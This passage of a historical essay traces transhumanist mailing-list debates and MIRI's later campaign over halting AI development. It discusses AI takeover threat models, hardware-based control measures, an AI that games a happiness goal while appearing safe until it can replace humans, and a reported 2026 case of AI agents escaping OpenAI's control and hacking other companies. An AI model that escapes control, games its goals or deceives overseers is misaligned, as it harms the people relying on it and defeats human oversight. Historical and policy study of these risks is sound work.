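On 1 October Yudkowsky objected on moral grounds. He argued that if Leitl attacked a laboratory by mistake, he would have committed deliberate murder, and that if everyone followed Leitl's rule, people who distrusted uploading could kill the researchers Leitl was relying on. Leitl answered that the danger was still decades away and that he did not want to rule out any option in advance. He favoured settling space, which would protect people from grey goo and engineered diseases, but not from a superintelligence. He considered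 runaway AI worse than grey goo, so he had little reason to accept Yudkowsky's argument for building AI before nanotechnology.

Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, thought Leitl was far too confident. He listed what had to be true before an evolved AI could end the world. The method had to work, the AI had to keep improving without getting stuck, and it had to want to destroy humanity and be able to do so. He added that the outcome also had to be bad. Replacing humans with a vastly more aware intelligence "may not be entirely evil", he wrote, although he did not say it should happen. The archive omits the author's name from this message, but J. R. Molloy named Finney when replying to it an hour later.

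The argument changed Leitl's mind, though not in the way his opponents wanted. In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted on 2 October, Leitl said the logic had driven him to a position he would never have dreamed of holding before. He also asked the Singularity Institute to reconsider whether it would end up with the AI it intended. Yudkowsky replied that his team would study the AI's behaviour before the final step. They would go ahead if the AI had changed its own philosophy or design at least once without help, had remained Friendly, and had become clearly more altruistic than its programmers.

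Leitl's proposal was milder than his talk of nuclear weapons. On 3 October he wrote that nobody should regulate AI until it came close to a dangerous threshold, and that people should push the technology further as long as it did not kill everyone. He expected enforcement to start doing more harm than good fairly early. He thought it could not contain even most of the danger, but might reduce the number of projects capable of causing a catastrophe. Two days later Samantha Atkins, another member, quoted him as saying that relinquishment could not be sustained. Leitl wanted governments to cut off only the most dangerous lines of research, for a limited time, and said he hoped to reach transcendence "by not dying".

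Yudkowsky asked how humanity would ever get past the dangerous period if governments outlawed nanotechnology, AI and uploading. This was a good question, although Leitl had not proposed to outlaw all three. Samantha Atkins objected that cutting off research without a shared vision of the future or public support would itself be dangerous. She wanted humans to become the superintelligence instead of building one separate from themselves. Leitl said he was all for that, so he and Atkins had similar hopes, but they disagreed about the use of force.

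In a related exchange, Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute predicted that there would be no "Turing Police" tracking down AIs within the next twenty years. Finney was less sure, because he expected superhuman AI to take longer and to arrive gradually, so the public would see it coming and might well demand restrictions. He then clarified, "I was predicting, not recommending". Finney is useful evidence because he thought restrictions were realistic and still did not ask for them. But he also doubted that AI would soon be dangerous, which is reason enough not to want a ban.

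By November Brian Atkins was joking that the institute had a bunker and a small arsenal in case the dissenters "Eugene or den Otter" turned up. Spike Jones, another member, then asked more seriously why the institute did not discuss safeguards as often as nanotechnology researchers did. Atkins replied that it planned to reduce all possible risks before switching the AI on, though it had no current plans for an off switch. He also mentioned a rival project that he thought had some chance of "waking up" by 2003.

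This shows how close the race seemed to him and why a halt by his own side might have looked pointless. In *AI safeguards*, More (2000) responded by describing a session on whether machine intelligence was a threat or an opportunity, which he was planning for an Extropy Institute retreat. The topics he named included the pace of AI, the feasibility of safeguards, and ways of merging people with their technology, but not a halt.

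### "Keeping AI at bay", April and May 2001

The fullest argument about delay began in late April 2001, when Jerry Mitchell asked the Extropians how he could help to create a singularity. Leitl recommended a career in research, preferably neuroscience or nanotechnology. When Aleks Jakulin suggested some tools for programming an AI, Leitl replied on 30 April that an AI was too complex for humans to write. He thought a powerful enough computer might evolve one, but he advised people not to try because the AI could then consume the world.

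Under the new title "Keeping AI at bay", Leitl asked whether the others habitually let their children play soccer on a minefield. He said a non-negligible chance of catastrophe was enough to make the attempt a monumentally bad idea. He thought Joy was right about the danger, but he dismissed the word "relinquishment" and asked everyone to "just hold the horses until we're ready".

Yudkowsky answered the same day that nobody could eliminate existential risk entirely, so the question was how to minimise it. He compared two options:

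- Going ahead, with a certain risk of 20 percent.
- Trying to stop, with a 1 percent chance of no risk and a 99 percent chance of a 60 percent risk, because rogue groups would develop the technology in secret.

The total risk of trying to stop is 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 0.60, or 59.4 percent, almost three times the 20 percent risk of going ahead. Yudkowsky thought Joy preferred the worse option because he could not emotionally tolerate any existential risk, and so treated both as equally disastrous.

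The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on numbers he did not justify. The table keeps his 20 percent and his assumption that a successful halt removes all the risk, and changes only the risk after a failed attempt.

| Risk if the attempt fails | Chance of success needed to make the attempt worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | More than 78 percent |
| 60 percent | More than 67 percent |
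| 30 percent | More than 33 percent |
| 20 percent | Any chance at all |

If a failed halt does no harm, even the 1 percent chance of success is worth taking, so Yudkowsky needed to show that failure would make matters much worse. He made the same point with different numbers six weeks later in *Creating Friendly AI*, so the numbers seem to be illustrations rather than estimates.

His sum also includes only risk, leaving out the people who would die during a delay and the value of a future that started late. Including either would have strengthened his case, and he was writing to a list full of people who hoped to live for centuries. If he had mainly been worried about daily deaths, he would probably have mentioned them. The omission fits what he had told Bostrom in 1998, but it is not conclusive, since Leitl had asked about risk, and someone who thinks a halt would triple the danger needs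 no further objections.

At the end of the message, Yudkowsky answered Leitl's question about whether waiting was too much to ask. He said it was, unless Leitl could explain why slowing down would reduce the risk in as much detail as Yudkowsky had explained why it would increase it. Taken literally, this means he would support a delay if somebody showed that it was safer. That was easy to offer because he clearly did not expect anyone to succeed, but More had said in print that better odds of survival would not be enough.

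The science-fiction writer Damien Broderick asked Leitl what being "ready" meant. Leitl replied on 1 May that he wanted to make people less vulnerable before AI arrived. He argued that computers were improving much faster than the software written for them, so more and more computing power was being used poorly. If someone bred an AI that could exploit this power and released it onto the network, humans would quickly lose control and might die as a side effect of its actions.

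Leitl thought uploading would take longer because the brain has no clean design for an engineer to copy. The first uploads would have to imitate individual neurons and would be far slower than an AI running on the same hardware. If people had time to improve the method, they could gradually become as capable as the AIs, and the danger would disappear because nobody could tell the two apart. He admitted this might go wrong too. Some people would refuse to upload and would probably die, unless others uploaded them by force, and the earliest uploads might not wait for everyone else.

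This was a better answer than Yudkowsky had received in October, but it implies a very long delay. Yudkowsky had forecast uploading for 2040. Leitl feared AI because unused computing power was building up, but that build-up also makes a delay harder to maintain, as Yudkowsky argued in his policy chapter that June.

Anders Sandberg questioned whether software would improve in one sudden jump. He argued that if hardware progress slowed for a while, companies would have a strong reason to use their existing computers better, and would gradually close the gap. Leitl joked that Sandberg was no fun to argue with because he noticed every weak point, and conceded that getting evolved AI started might take several decades. He also hoped for a very large computer worm, which might frighten people into securing the network. A more secure network would have made the world a little readier, in his sense,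 without a halt to AI research.

Others argued about whether an AI would care about people. Samantha Atkins believed that respect for other minds comes from intelligence itself. In reply, John Marlow observed that humans value other animals less the further they fall below us in intelligence, and asked where an AI would draw the line. By 3 May Brian Atkins and others were discussing whether evolved machines would be fragile and whether they would have emotions.

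On 4 May Damien Sullivan asked why anyone would want to create minds like a god. Leitl referred him to Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Goertzel, and said he himself was interested only in "incremental patches to the human condition". He expected humans living among such AIs to become side players and soon dwindle into insignificance. He said what he wanted to wait for, but did not explain in the thread how to make everyone wait. The others moved on to chip design and chess, which they found easier to discuss.

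### Hibbard's three options, May 2003

Two years later Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, started a similar argument on SL4. Hibbard (2003) criticised the Singularity Institute in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* for ignoring politics. He expected rich companies and governments to build the most powerful AIs and give them selfish goals, unless a strong public movement forced them to do otherwise.

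On 10 May Yudkowsky replied that few people want to destroy the world and that he was worried about people doing it by accident. He rejected three assumptions he saw in Hibbard's proposals: that everyone's AI would improve gradually at about the same rate, that making an AI moral was easy, and that officials could tell whether a design was safe by inspecting it. He said he could not write rules that would protect a project unless its researchers already understood the problem well enough to write the rules themselves. He did not argue against regulation on the grounds that it would postpone the benefits of AI.

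On 26 May Hibbard described three possible policies:

- Prohibit AI, as Joy wanted. Hibbard thought this technically impossible, because nobody could prevent outlaw projects without stopping technological progress worldwide. It was also politically unlikely, since people would want the benefits and would struggle to agree on where to stop.
- Leave AI unregulated, which he said was the position of the institute and most SL4 members. He thought this would almost certainly produce an unsafe AI, and that a frightened public would not allow it anyway.
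- Regulate AI, which he called the best of several bad choices. He expected real machine intelligence to be decades away, so the rules would not interfere with research until somebody made a breakthrough.

Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would improve the chances of a safe singularity, and said that no previous advocate of regulation had been able to do so. Hibbard answered on 29 May with a detailed plan. Any machine that could learn and perform more than about 10¹⁵ operations a second would have to start with human happiness as its only goal. A stricter version would allow only a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build such machines.

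Hibbard wanted to enforce the rule mainly through hardware, because relatively few factories make chips. Powerful chips would contain a device that detected when they were part of a large cluster and shut them down unless the owner had an inspection certificate. Governments could also restrict the fastest chips to inspected computing centres, use informers to find secret projects, and sign treaties with an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. He admitted that a breakthrough in hardware or a very efficient AI program could defeat the plan.

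Hibbard's message gave members of SL4 at least one proposal for controlling hardware. Its threshold would now be outdated, however. He expected existing chip technology to reach its limits at around 10¹² operations a second, and a single H100 chip now performs about 10¹⁵.

Yudkowsky's replies attacked other parts of the plan. In a passage Hibbard quoted, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI trained to produce happy faces and voices could satisfy its goal with drugs or enormous numbers of tiny mannequins, and that it would appear to work until it was powerful enough to replace us. This is a serious objection to Hibbard's goal, but it doesn't apply to his chip controls, which could enforce a halt just as well. Yudkowsky also wrote that "There is no divine right of democracy" and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew.

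Hibbard called prohibition impossible but proposed most of the measures it would need. He had one good reason to consider his own rules more feasible, since they had to last only until a safe AI existed. A temporary pause would have had a similar advantage, but it was not among his three options. He was also not a neutral judge of prohibition, because he hoped superintelligent AI would make people happier and more tolerant.

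The argument remained unresolved. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked whether the institute intended to build AI before anyone else and take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked how it would get others to adopt a friendly design without government action. The question was fair, because Yudkowsky rejected both a ban and regulation, which left little except persuasion and building AI first.

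### "Why playing it safe is the most dangerous thing", February 2006

Philip Goetz made an explicit case for recklessness on SL4 in February 2006. Goertzel summarised it in what he called a caricature, and on 24 February Goetz accepted the summary as what he had meant. According to the summary, a small independent team should build an AGI of unknown safety if it can finish before people in power build a harmful one, and if they will build theirs before anyone can build a provably safe one.

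According to the summary, Goetz agreed that a long period of peaceful study would be better in principle. He thought it wasn't feasible, because the people in power would soon fund a quick and unsafe AI and deliberately design it to produce totalitarianism. His argument depends on his low opinion of governments as well as on feasibility, since there would be no reason to hurry if the independent team's AI were as likely to be harmful as the government's.

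Goetz gave the independent team about even odds of a good outcome, reasoning that nobody can know what happens after a singularity. But not knowing the outcome doesn't make the odds even, just as someone who doesn't know how to fly a plane shouldn't expect to land it safely half the time.

Goetz also proposed a rule for desperate situations, which he thought explained why poor people buy lottery tickets. Under this rule, a person whose life is not worth living can ignore how bad the bad outcomes are, because suicide is always available, and should consider only the chance of a good one. Suppose a cautious policy is certain to produce a slightly bad world, worth −1, while a reckless policy has a 10 percent chance of a world worth 50 and a 90 percent chance of one worth −100. The reckless policy has an expected value of −85, but Goetz's rule counts only the good outcomes, so the reckless policy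 scores 5 and the cautious one scores 0.

The rule fails if people cannot escape the bad outcome, and a totalitarian superintelligence might not let them. It also lets one person gamble with the lives of others who don't find their situation desperate. Goetz said human extinction might be a likely outcome, but that he had been talking about the extinction of all life, which he considered definitely bad and unlikely. Anyone more attached to human beings would have had a much stronger reason to look for another way to delay AI.

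### The positions compared

| Person | Date | Hopes | View of feasibility | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 1998 | A singularity at any time in the next thousand years | Delay gives humanity time to destroy itself | Hurry |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Posthuman life, including for people now alive | Did not say whether a delay was achievable | Wait if it greatly improves the odds |
| Den Otter | 1999 | To become a superintelligence himself | Gave no method of enforcing a delay | Delay at almost any cost |
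| Unnamed member | 2000 | Nonbiological descendants | Did not discuss it | Doubted the case for opposing AI |
| Clements | 2000 | Humans who modify themselves | Nobody is in control | Accept the change |
| Finney | 2000 | Open to more aware successors | Restrictions might well come | Did not recommend them |
| Leitl | 2000–2001 | Survival, eventually by uploading | Partial control for a limited time | Hold back the most dangerous work |
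| Yudkowsky | 2001 | Friendly AI | An attempt would greatly increase the risk | No delay unless someone shows it is safer |
| Hibbard | 2003 | AI that serves human happiness | Regulation possible, prohibition impossible | Regulate |
| Goetz | 2006 | The survival of life, not necessarily of humans | People in power would exploit a delay | Build quickly |

The direct test of motive is what people said they would do if a delay could work. Goetz's preference for peaceful study and Yudkowsky's offer to Leitl suggest that both writers cared whether a delay was feasible. The unnamed member's defence of mind children suggests the opposite, since it would be an equally strong objection to a ban that worked.

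Den Otter and Leitl show that people could hope for a posthuman life and still want to delay AI. Both saw a route to that life that didn't depend on an AI built by somebody else. Den Otter wanted to transform himself, and Leitl was waiting for uploading, so they would have lost relatively little from a halt to AI. Yudkowsky would have lost much more, because he expected AI itself to bring the good future and prevent other disasters. This supports a narrower version of the values explanation, in which how people expected to reach a posthuman life mattered more than how much they wanted one.

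Leitl is also the only one of these people who reported moving towards restriction during the argument. He kept his hopes and still said that relinquishment could not last, so he can't have moved because he had come to think it feasible. He said he was following the logic of preventing a catastrophe, which suggests that a strong enough fear of AI could move someone towards restriction despite serious doubts about enforcement.

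The lists can't show whether people without transhumanist hopes also thought a halt impossible, because such people rarely joined. They do show how often distrust of government appeared alongside the other reasons. That distrust is hard to classify. Yudkowsky, for example, expressed both a belief that officials are incompetent, which is a reason to expect a ban to fail, and a dislike of coercion, which is a reason not to want one to succeed.

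### How far to trust the posts

The archives are incomplete and sometimes wrong. Some messages from 2000 no longer show who wrote them, and Sandberg's reply to Leitl is timestamped about an hour and forty minutes before the message it answers. Hibbard, who was one side of the SL4 dispute, chose what to preserve of the exchange on his own website, and in one case he kept only a short extract from Yudkowsky's reply.

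The posters were also an unusually vocal minority. Roughly twenty people appear in these exchanges, while the Extropians list alone had hundreds of readers. Mindplex describes More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky as very influential on the list, so their opinions probably mattered more than most, but the readers who stayed silent may have disagreed with them. Hibbard said that most SL4 members opposed regulation, but this was his impression while losing an argument there, and he did not cite a poll.

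People also wrote to win arguments, to amuse each other and to provoke. Leitl's nuclear threat is probably weaker evidence of what he wanted than his later request for a limited period of control. In December 2004 Yudkowsky warned on SL4 that people's answers tend to change with the questions others press on them, even wrong ones, and said he struggled with this himself. He answered Leitl about extinction because Leitl pressed him on it.

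Nobody on the Extropians list had to persuade the others that aging was bad or that a posthuman life was worth having. This makes it harder to tell why Yudkowsky left the deaths that delay would cause out of his calculation. They may not have influenced him, or he may have left them out because everyone reading already took them for granted.

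## MIRI's turn to advocating a halt

In 2001 Yudkowsky told Leitl that waiting was too much to ask unless somebody could show it was safer. In 2023 he called for an indefinite worldwide stop to the training of more powerful AI, and MIRI made a halt its main aim. Its leaders still wanted humanity to build a superintelligence one day and hoped for a posthuman future, so the change is a fairly good test of whether those hopes had kept them from supporting a halt earlier.

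### "Death with dignity"

MIRI ran out of research it considered promising before it called for a halt to AI development. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led the organisation, wrote that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". His pessimism was sincere, although the post's title was an April Fool's joke.

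*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply that objected to this framing as demotivating, summarizes his claims. He holds that alignment (getting an AI to pursue what people actually want) is extremely hard and that nobody has a plan that could plausibly work. He concludes that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should try to raise the log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction. On a logarithmic scale every doubling of the odds counts the same, so raising the chance of survival from 1 percent to about 2 counts as much as raising it from 10 to about 18.

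By this rule, a plan that will probably fail can still be worth trying. Yet when a reader suggested buying time by halting the supply of computer chips and shunning researchers who made AI more capable, Yudkowsky asked how likely that was to work, and whether the world would survive even with "three or six more years". The same reader then proposed enhancing human intelligence. Yudkowsky doubted there was time, but favoured starting anyway. He may have been harsher on the first idea because the reader had presented it as a desperate measure that might require breaking ordinary ethical rules.

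### The TIME article

Less than a year later, on 29 March 2023, *TIME* published Yudkowsky's response to an open letter calling for a six-month pause. He had not signed the letter, because he thought it asked for far too little. He expected a superintelligence built under anything like present conditions to kill everyone on Earth, and he thought that learning to build a safe one could easily take thirty years.

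Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted governments to stop all large training runs, including their own and their militaries', and to shut down the large chip clusters companies use for them. Governments would limit the computing power anyone could use for training, lower the limit as algorithms improved, and track every advanced chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he thought the members should be willing to bomb it, even at some risk of nuclear war. He considered an exception for AI trained only to solve problems in biology, but said he would drop it if it complicated the agreement at all.

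In 2001 Yudkowsky argued that humanity was not united enough to give up a technology. His 2023 plan for a halt needed less unity, because a coalition of nuclear powers could impose it on countries that refused to join. In a note added two days after publication, he still predicted that governments would not adopt it.

### What MIRI asks for

In January 2024, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and public communication would probably now take priority over research. MIRI wanted an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. If governments were not ready for that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

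Bourgon gave no length of time. In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI (2024) wrote of stopping frontier development "for a very long time", until the world found a realistic way forward. Gretta Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that only a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development would prevent humanity's destruction. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended the research.

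Yudkowsky and Soares took the argument to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller published in September 2025. They wrote in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, part of the book's online supplement, that they did not expect governments to pass such a treaty immediately and had drafted it for a world whose leaders understood the danger.

In November 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. By 2025 about thirty models had already used more than ten times as many. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any run above 10²². Owners of clusters more powerful than sixteen H100 chips (about $500,000 worth) would have to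 move them into monitored buildings. Companies could keep developing narrow AI for medicine, science and industry, but the governing body could restrict or ban research on more efficient chips and training methods.

The demands have varied somewhat:

| Date | What would stop | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 (Yudkowsky) | All large training runs | No date or condition; he thought safety might take thirty years or more |
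| January 2024 (MIRI) | Progress toward smarter-than-human AI | A drastic improvement in understanding, and enough security to keep AI from malicious or careless people |
| November 2025 (MIRI's draft treaty) | Training above 10²⁴ operations and research leading toward superintelligence | AI development can continue without the risks |
| Late 2026 (MIRI's website) | AI development altogether | A solution to the alignment problem |

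None of these conditions comes with a test, and Bourgon admitted that regulators might struggle to tell when it was safe to go on. Under the draft treaty, members would hold a review conference every three years, but China and the United States would each have a veto over looser limits, so either could prolong the halt. A country could leave after twelve months' notice, during which the others could take steps to ensure it could not build a superintelligence.

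In the LessWrong discussion of *New Report*, MIRI's announcement of the draft, one participant responded to the complaint that the draft has no exit plan by saying that it creates a body that can change the rules, which is about as much of a plan as the alternatives have. The comparison seems fair, but people who fear a permanent halt would probably want to know what evidence could persuade that body to end it.

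### MIRI in late 2026

MIRI now describes its earlier efforts as a failure and calls stopping AI development altogether "the only reasonable response". Taken literally, this goes further than the draft treaty, which would allow narrow AI. In October 2026 Soares estimated that AI could cause human extinction within a decade, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026). In November MIRI began an advertising campaign with a video it intended to show in cinemas. In *rcc's Shortform* (2026), rcc thought the video was unlikely to persuade newcomers because it didn't define superintelligence or explain why superintelligence would threaten anyone.

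The politics had changed a great deal since the *TIME* article. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, described a summer in which AI agents escaped from OpenAI's control and hacked other companies. MIRI said that AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees had called for a possible slowdown. In September, world leaders at the United Nations spoke about reining in the race to superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, welcomed this but also wanted practical solutions.

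A treaty is still a long way off. When Aaron Scher and his colleagues at MIRI republished the draft in July 2026, they wrote in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that the political will did not yet exist. MIRI answers that political will for a policy is often missing until it suddenly appears. It proposes that the United States and China begin with easier steps, such as promising not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure and giving notice of large training runs. Wei Dai had complained that people worried about AI did hardly any work of this kind during the field's first twenty years.

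### The hopes that remained

In a footnote to the 2024 strategy, Bourgon wrote that MIRI would consider it "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence, and he cited a 2022 essay in which Soares had explained why. Soares guessed, with odds of about four to one, that if humanity never had superintelligence, it would eventually lose control of its part of the universe to aliens or to AIs they had built. He called the numbers rough and unstable. Even without aliens, he expected such a future to be far worse than one in which people had a superintelligence they could trust.

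Soares also hoped that humans would create minds in silicon, befriend them and explore the galaxies with them. He wanted his descendants to have values that would astonish him. These are recognisably the hopes of people on the Extropians list, and he expressed them only months before MIRI began to campaign for a halt.

According to another of Bourgon's footnotes, MIRI's leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares, both think that people should enhance human minds, for example by uploading them, before attempting alignment. The smarter people this produces should then work out how to build a safe superintelligence. Soares prefers this route partly because it is less risky and partly because it is easier to tell whether it has worked.

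Yudkowsky gave his reasons in a January 2026 discussion with Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More. Stellar Moments quotes him saying that "a lot of humans start out friendly". He thought researchers could tell whether they had made a person smarter, but could not tell from a young AI's good behaviour whether it would stay friendly once it was much smarter than they were. He imagined a hundred extremely cautious uploads modifying one member of the group, watching what happened and slowly continuing from there.

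Mindplex reports instead that he remained sceptical of augmentation. Neither source is ideal, because the Mindplex writer is a transhumanist who disagrees with him and the Stellar Moments summary is unsigned. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since Mindplex was describing a proposal to merge with AI or use it to improve human thinking. The Stellar Moments account also fits what Bourgon had written two years earlier.

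Enhancement also has problems. An upload that alters itself might lose its friendliness, and it could copy itself as easily as an AI can. A halt might also slow enhancement, because the draft treaty would restrict research on better AI chips, and Sandberg said in the same discussion that brain emulation becomes more feasible as AI lowers the cost of data centres. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* asked whether MIRI might do more good by speeding up enhancement than by promoting a halt. But in 2022 Yudkowsky did not expect enhancement to arrive before AI, and if he was right, AI would have to be halted for enhancement to come first.

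MIRI rarely mentions these hopes in its campaign. *Positive visions for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people who work on policy avoid talking about benefits that sound like science fiction because they don't want to look weird, and that those who expect extinction are preoccupied with preventing it. Either would explain why MIRI rarely mentions these hopes even if it still holds them.

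The new position is close to the one that Leitl defended against Yudkowsky in 2001, when he wanted everyone to wait for uploading.

### Which beliefs changed

Bourgon said MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time and more hopeful that governments might act. Beliefs about how much time was left and who would build the AI may also have mattered.

Yudkowsky became much more pessimistic about alignment. In 2001 he had expected Friendliness to take less than a tenth as much work as the rest of an AI, but in 2022 he thought nobody had a workable plan. A member of MIRI who answered comments under Bourgon's post said they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without the premise that researchers would not solve alignment in time.

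Pessimism alone doesn't seem to have been enough to make MIRI advocate a halt. In 2014 the *Financial Times* reported that Soares saw only a 5 percent chance of programming adequate safeguards into advanced AI. He became more hopeful for a while after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the spirit of cooperation impressed him, and then less hopeful again. By October 2026 he had not paid into his retirement account for ten years. He was deeply pessimistic long before 2023, but MIRI spent those years on research and did not campaign for a halt.

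AGI also seemed closer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some people at MIRI had expected, and in an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years. But in the late 1990s Yudkowsky had also expected superintelligence within about ten years, and he had wanted it sooner. A short timeline is a reason to ask for a halt only if one already expects AI's arrival to be a disaster.

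His changed view of the people building AI undermined his old argument against a ban. In 2001 he feared that a ban would shift the lead from careful people to careless ones. By 2023 he thought nobody would succeed with present methods, so it hardly mattered who was ahead. According to Stellar Moments, he said in 2026 that he would not trust the people now working on AI safety at AI companies even if they could see exactly how their systems worked.

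This greatly changes the calculation he gave Leitl. With his figures from 2001, a halt needed a better than 67 percent chance of success to be worth attempting. Suppose that going ahead carries a 95 percent risk of extinction, that a successful halt would reduce this to 50 percent, and that a failed attempt would make extinction certain. The attempt is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above 10 percent. If failure would raise the risk only from 95 to 96 percent, a chance of a little over 2 percent is enough. When extinction is already almost certain, a failed halt can't raise the risk much. Greater pessimism about alignment could therefore have reversed Yudkowsky's position even if he still thought a halt was no more feasible than before.

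MIRI did come to think a halt more feasible, though, because politicians and the public took the danger more seriously than its staff had expected. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week. Hundreds of scientists and public figures, along with the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When Bourgon attended a forum at the US Senate, the majority leader opened it by asking the participants how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

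Much of this happened after the *TIME* article or in response to it, so it explains MIRI's change of strategy better than it explains Yudkowsky's decision to write. He mentioned only that some people outside the industry had suggested not building AGI when they heard about the danger, which gave him "a tiny flash of hope". His view of what a halt would require had hardly changed. In November 2021 he had dismissed a halt because governments would have to be willing to start nuclear wars over it, and sixteen months later he asked them to accept some risk of nuclear war.

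### Whether infeasibility had ever been enough

In the note to his *TIME* article, Yudkowsky explained that he had not asked for such a treaty earlier because he did not expect that option to be available, and had spent twenty years looking for others. He called the treaty horrible, but said that his dislike of it was not why he had waited.

However, he gave this explanation while advocating a halt, and he still expected everyone to die. Bourgon was only slightly more hopeful, writing that MIRI's policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to succeed. Thinking a halt infeasible was therefore not enough to keep either man from asking for one.

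MIRI probably turned to advocating a halt because its other plans came to look less likely to work. Suppose a halt has a 2 percent chance of saving the world and Friendly AI has a 30 percent chance, so it makes sense to work on Friendly AI. If Friendly AI's chance then falls to half a percent, a halt becomes the better plan, even though it is no more feasible than before.

Like a halt, MIRI's earlier plan was meant to prevent other people from building dangerous AI, but MIRI's leaders hoped that an AI they trusted would do this. In his 2022 essay, Soares wrote that AGI is hard to stop from spreading because it is software, and that the most promising solution he knew of was to use one of the first AGIs to stop it. MIRI's leaders turned to governments after they stopped expecting to have an AI they could trust to do this.

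This explains MIRI's choice of research better than its public statements. People who thought a halt was a good idea but unlikely could have argued for it publicly while researching something else. In 2001 Yudkowsky had a separate reason not to, because he thought even an unsuccessful campaign would do harm. By 2023 some of the world's largest companies were openly racing to build AI, so a campaign could do much less harm.

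The change also counts against the idea that transhumanist values alone were enough to make him reject a halt, since he kept those values and still asked for a halt that might outlast him. But they may have been enough in 2001, when he thought the risk was lower and expected AI to bring the future he wanted.

### Other explanations

One objection is that public opinion, the abilities of AI and MIRI's view of alignment all changed within a few years, so we can't tell from the reversal how much each contributed. Public interest may also have influenced MIRI in a less rational way, because people tend to put more effort into a message when an audience responds to it. In a December newsletter, MIRI (2025) told donors that its mission was "going well" and that its chief executive had just testified to the Canadian House of Commons. It was trying to raise $6 million, with $4.4 million from donors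 and $1.6 million from a matching grant. But Yudkowsky's despair was public a year before this audience appeared, so the attention can't have caused his despair.

MIRI had also lost its own chance to build a Friendly AI. The cynical version of this objection is that MIRI wanted the race cancelled because it could no longer win. Some readers suspected the signatories of the six-month letter of this motive, since a short pause might help companies that had fallen behind. MIRI, however, had no model to sell and would have gained no lead from a permanent ban on everyone. Its leaders may still have found it easier to oppose the project once it belonged to other people, because they would not have to give up their own work.

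A less cynical version is harder to answer. Yudkowsky had much less to lose from a halt once he had stopped counting on Friendly AI, and enhancement offered another route to the same future. His hopes could therefore have been a strong reason to reject a halt in 2001 and a weak one in 2023, even though they had not changed. The failure of MIRI's research both convinced him that alignment was very hard and ended his prospect of building a Friendly AI, so the timing can't show which explanation is right.

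His values may also have changed somewhat. On the Extropians list in 2000 he objected to coercion, but in 2023 he wanted governments to be willing to bomb data centres. He still condemned private violence and distinguished it from lawful force used by states, so he would presumably still object to Leitl's threat against individual laboratories. But he had become much more willing to let governments restrict what people may build, and his earlier refusal may have come partly from a stronger dislike of coercion.

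Max More shared many of Yudkowsky's early hopes but has not come to support a halt. In the 2026 discussion he did not see why many AIs with different training and different pressures on them would all turn against humans. He also thought current language models were reaching their limits. This is what one would expect if Yudkowsky came to support a halt mainly because of his beliefs about the danger. But More has always valued freedom from central control very highly, and he might oppose a world treaty on AI even if he shared Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk.

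## Cost-of-delay arguments against the 2023 pause proposals

Yudkowsky refused to sign the open letter of March 2023 because he thought it asked for too little. Others rejected it as too demanding, and some revived the argument that people die every day that AI is delayed. Yudkowsky had left that argument out of his own 2001 case against a halt.

### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for a public and verifiable pause, and for a government moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", while other AI research continued. More than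 31,000 people signed the letter, but the pause never took place.

Many signatories were optimistic about AI. The letter ends with the hope of a long "AI summer" in which people enjoy the systems they already have.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a much shorter and more demanding statement. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. According to the institute, the signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as politicians as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. More than 134,000 people have now signed. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that the statement called for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023.

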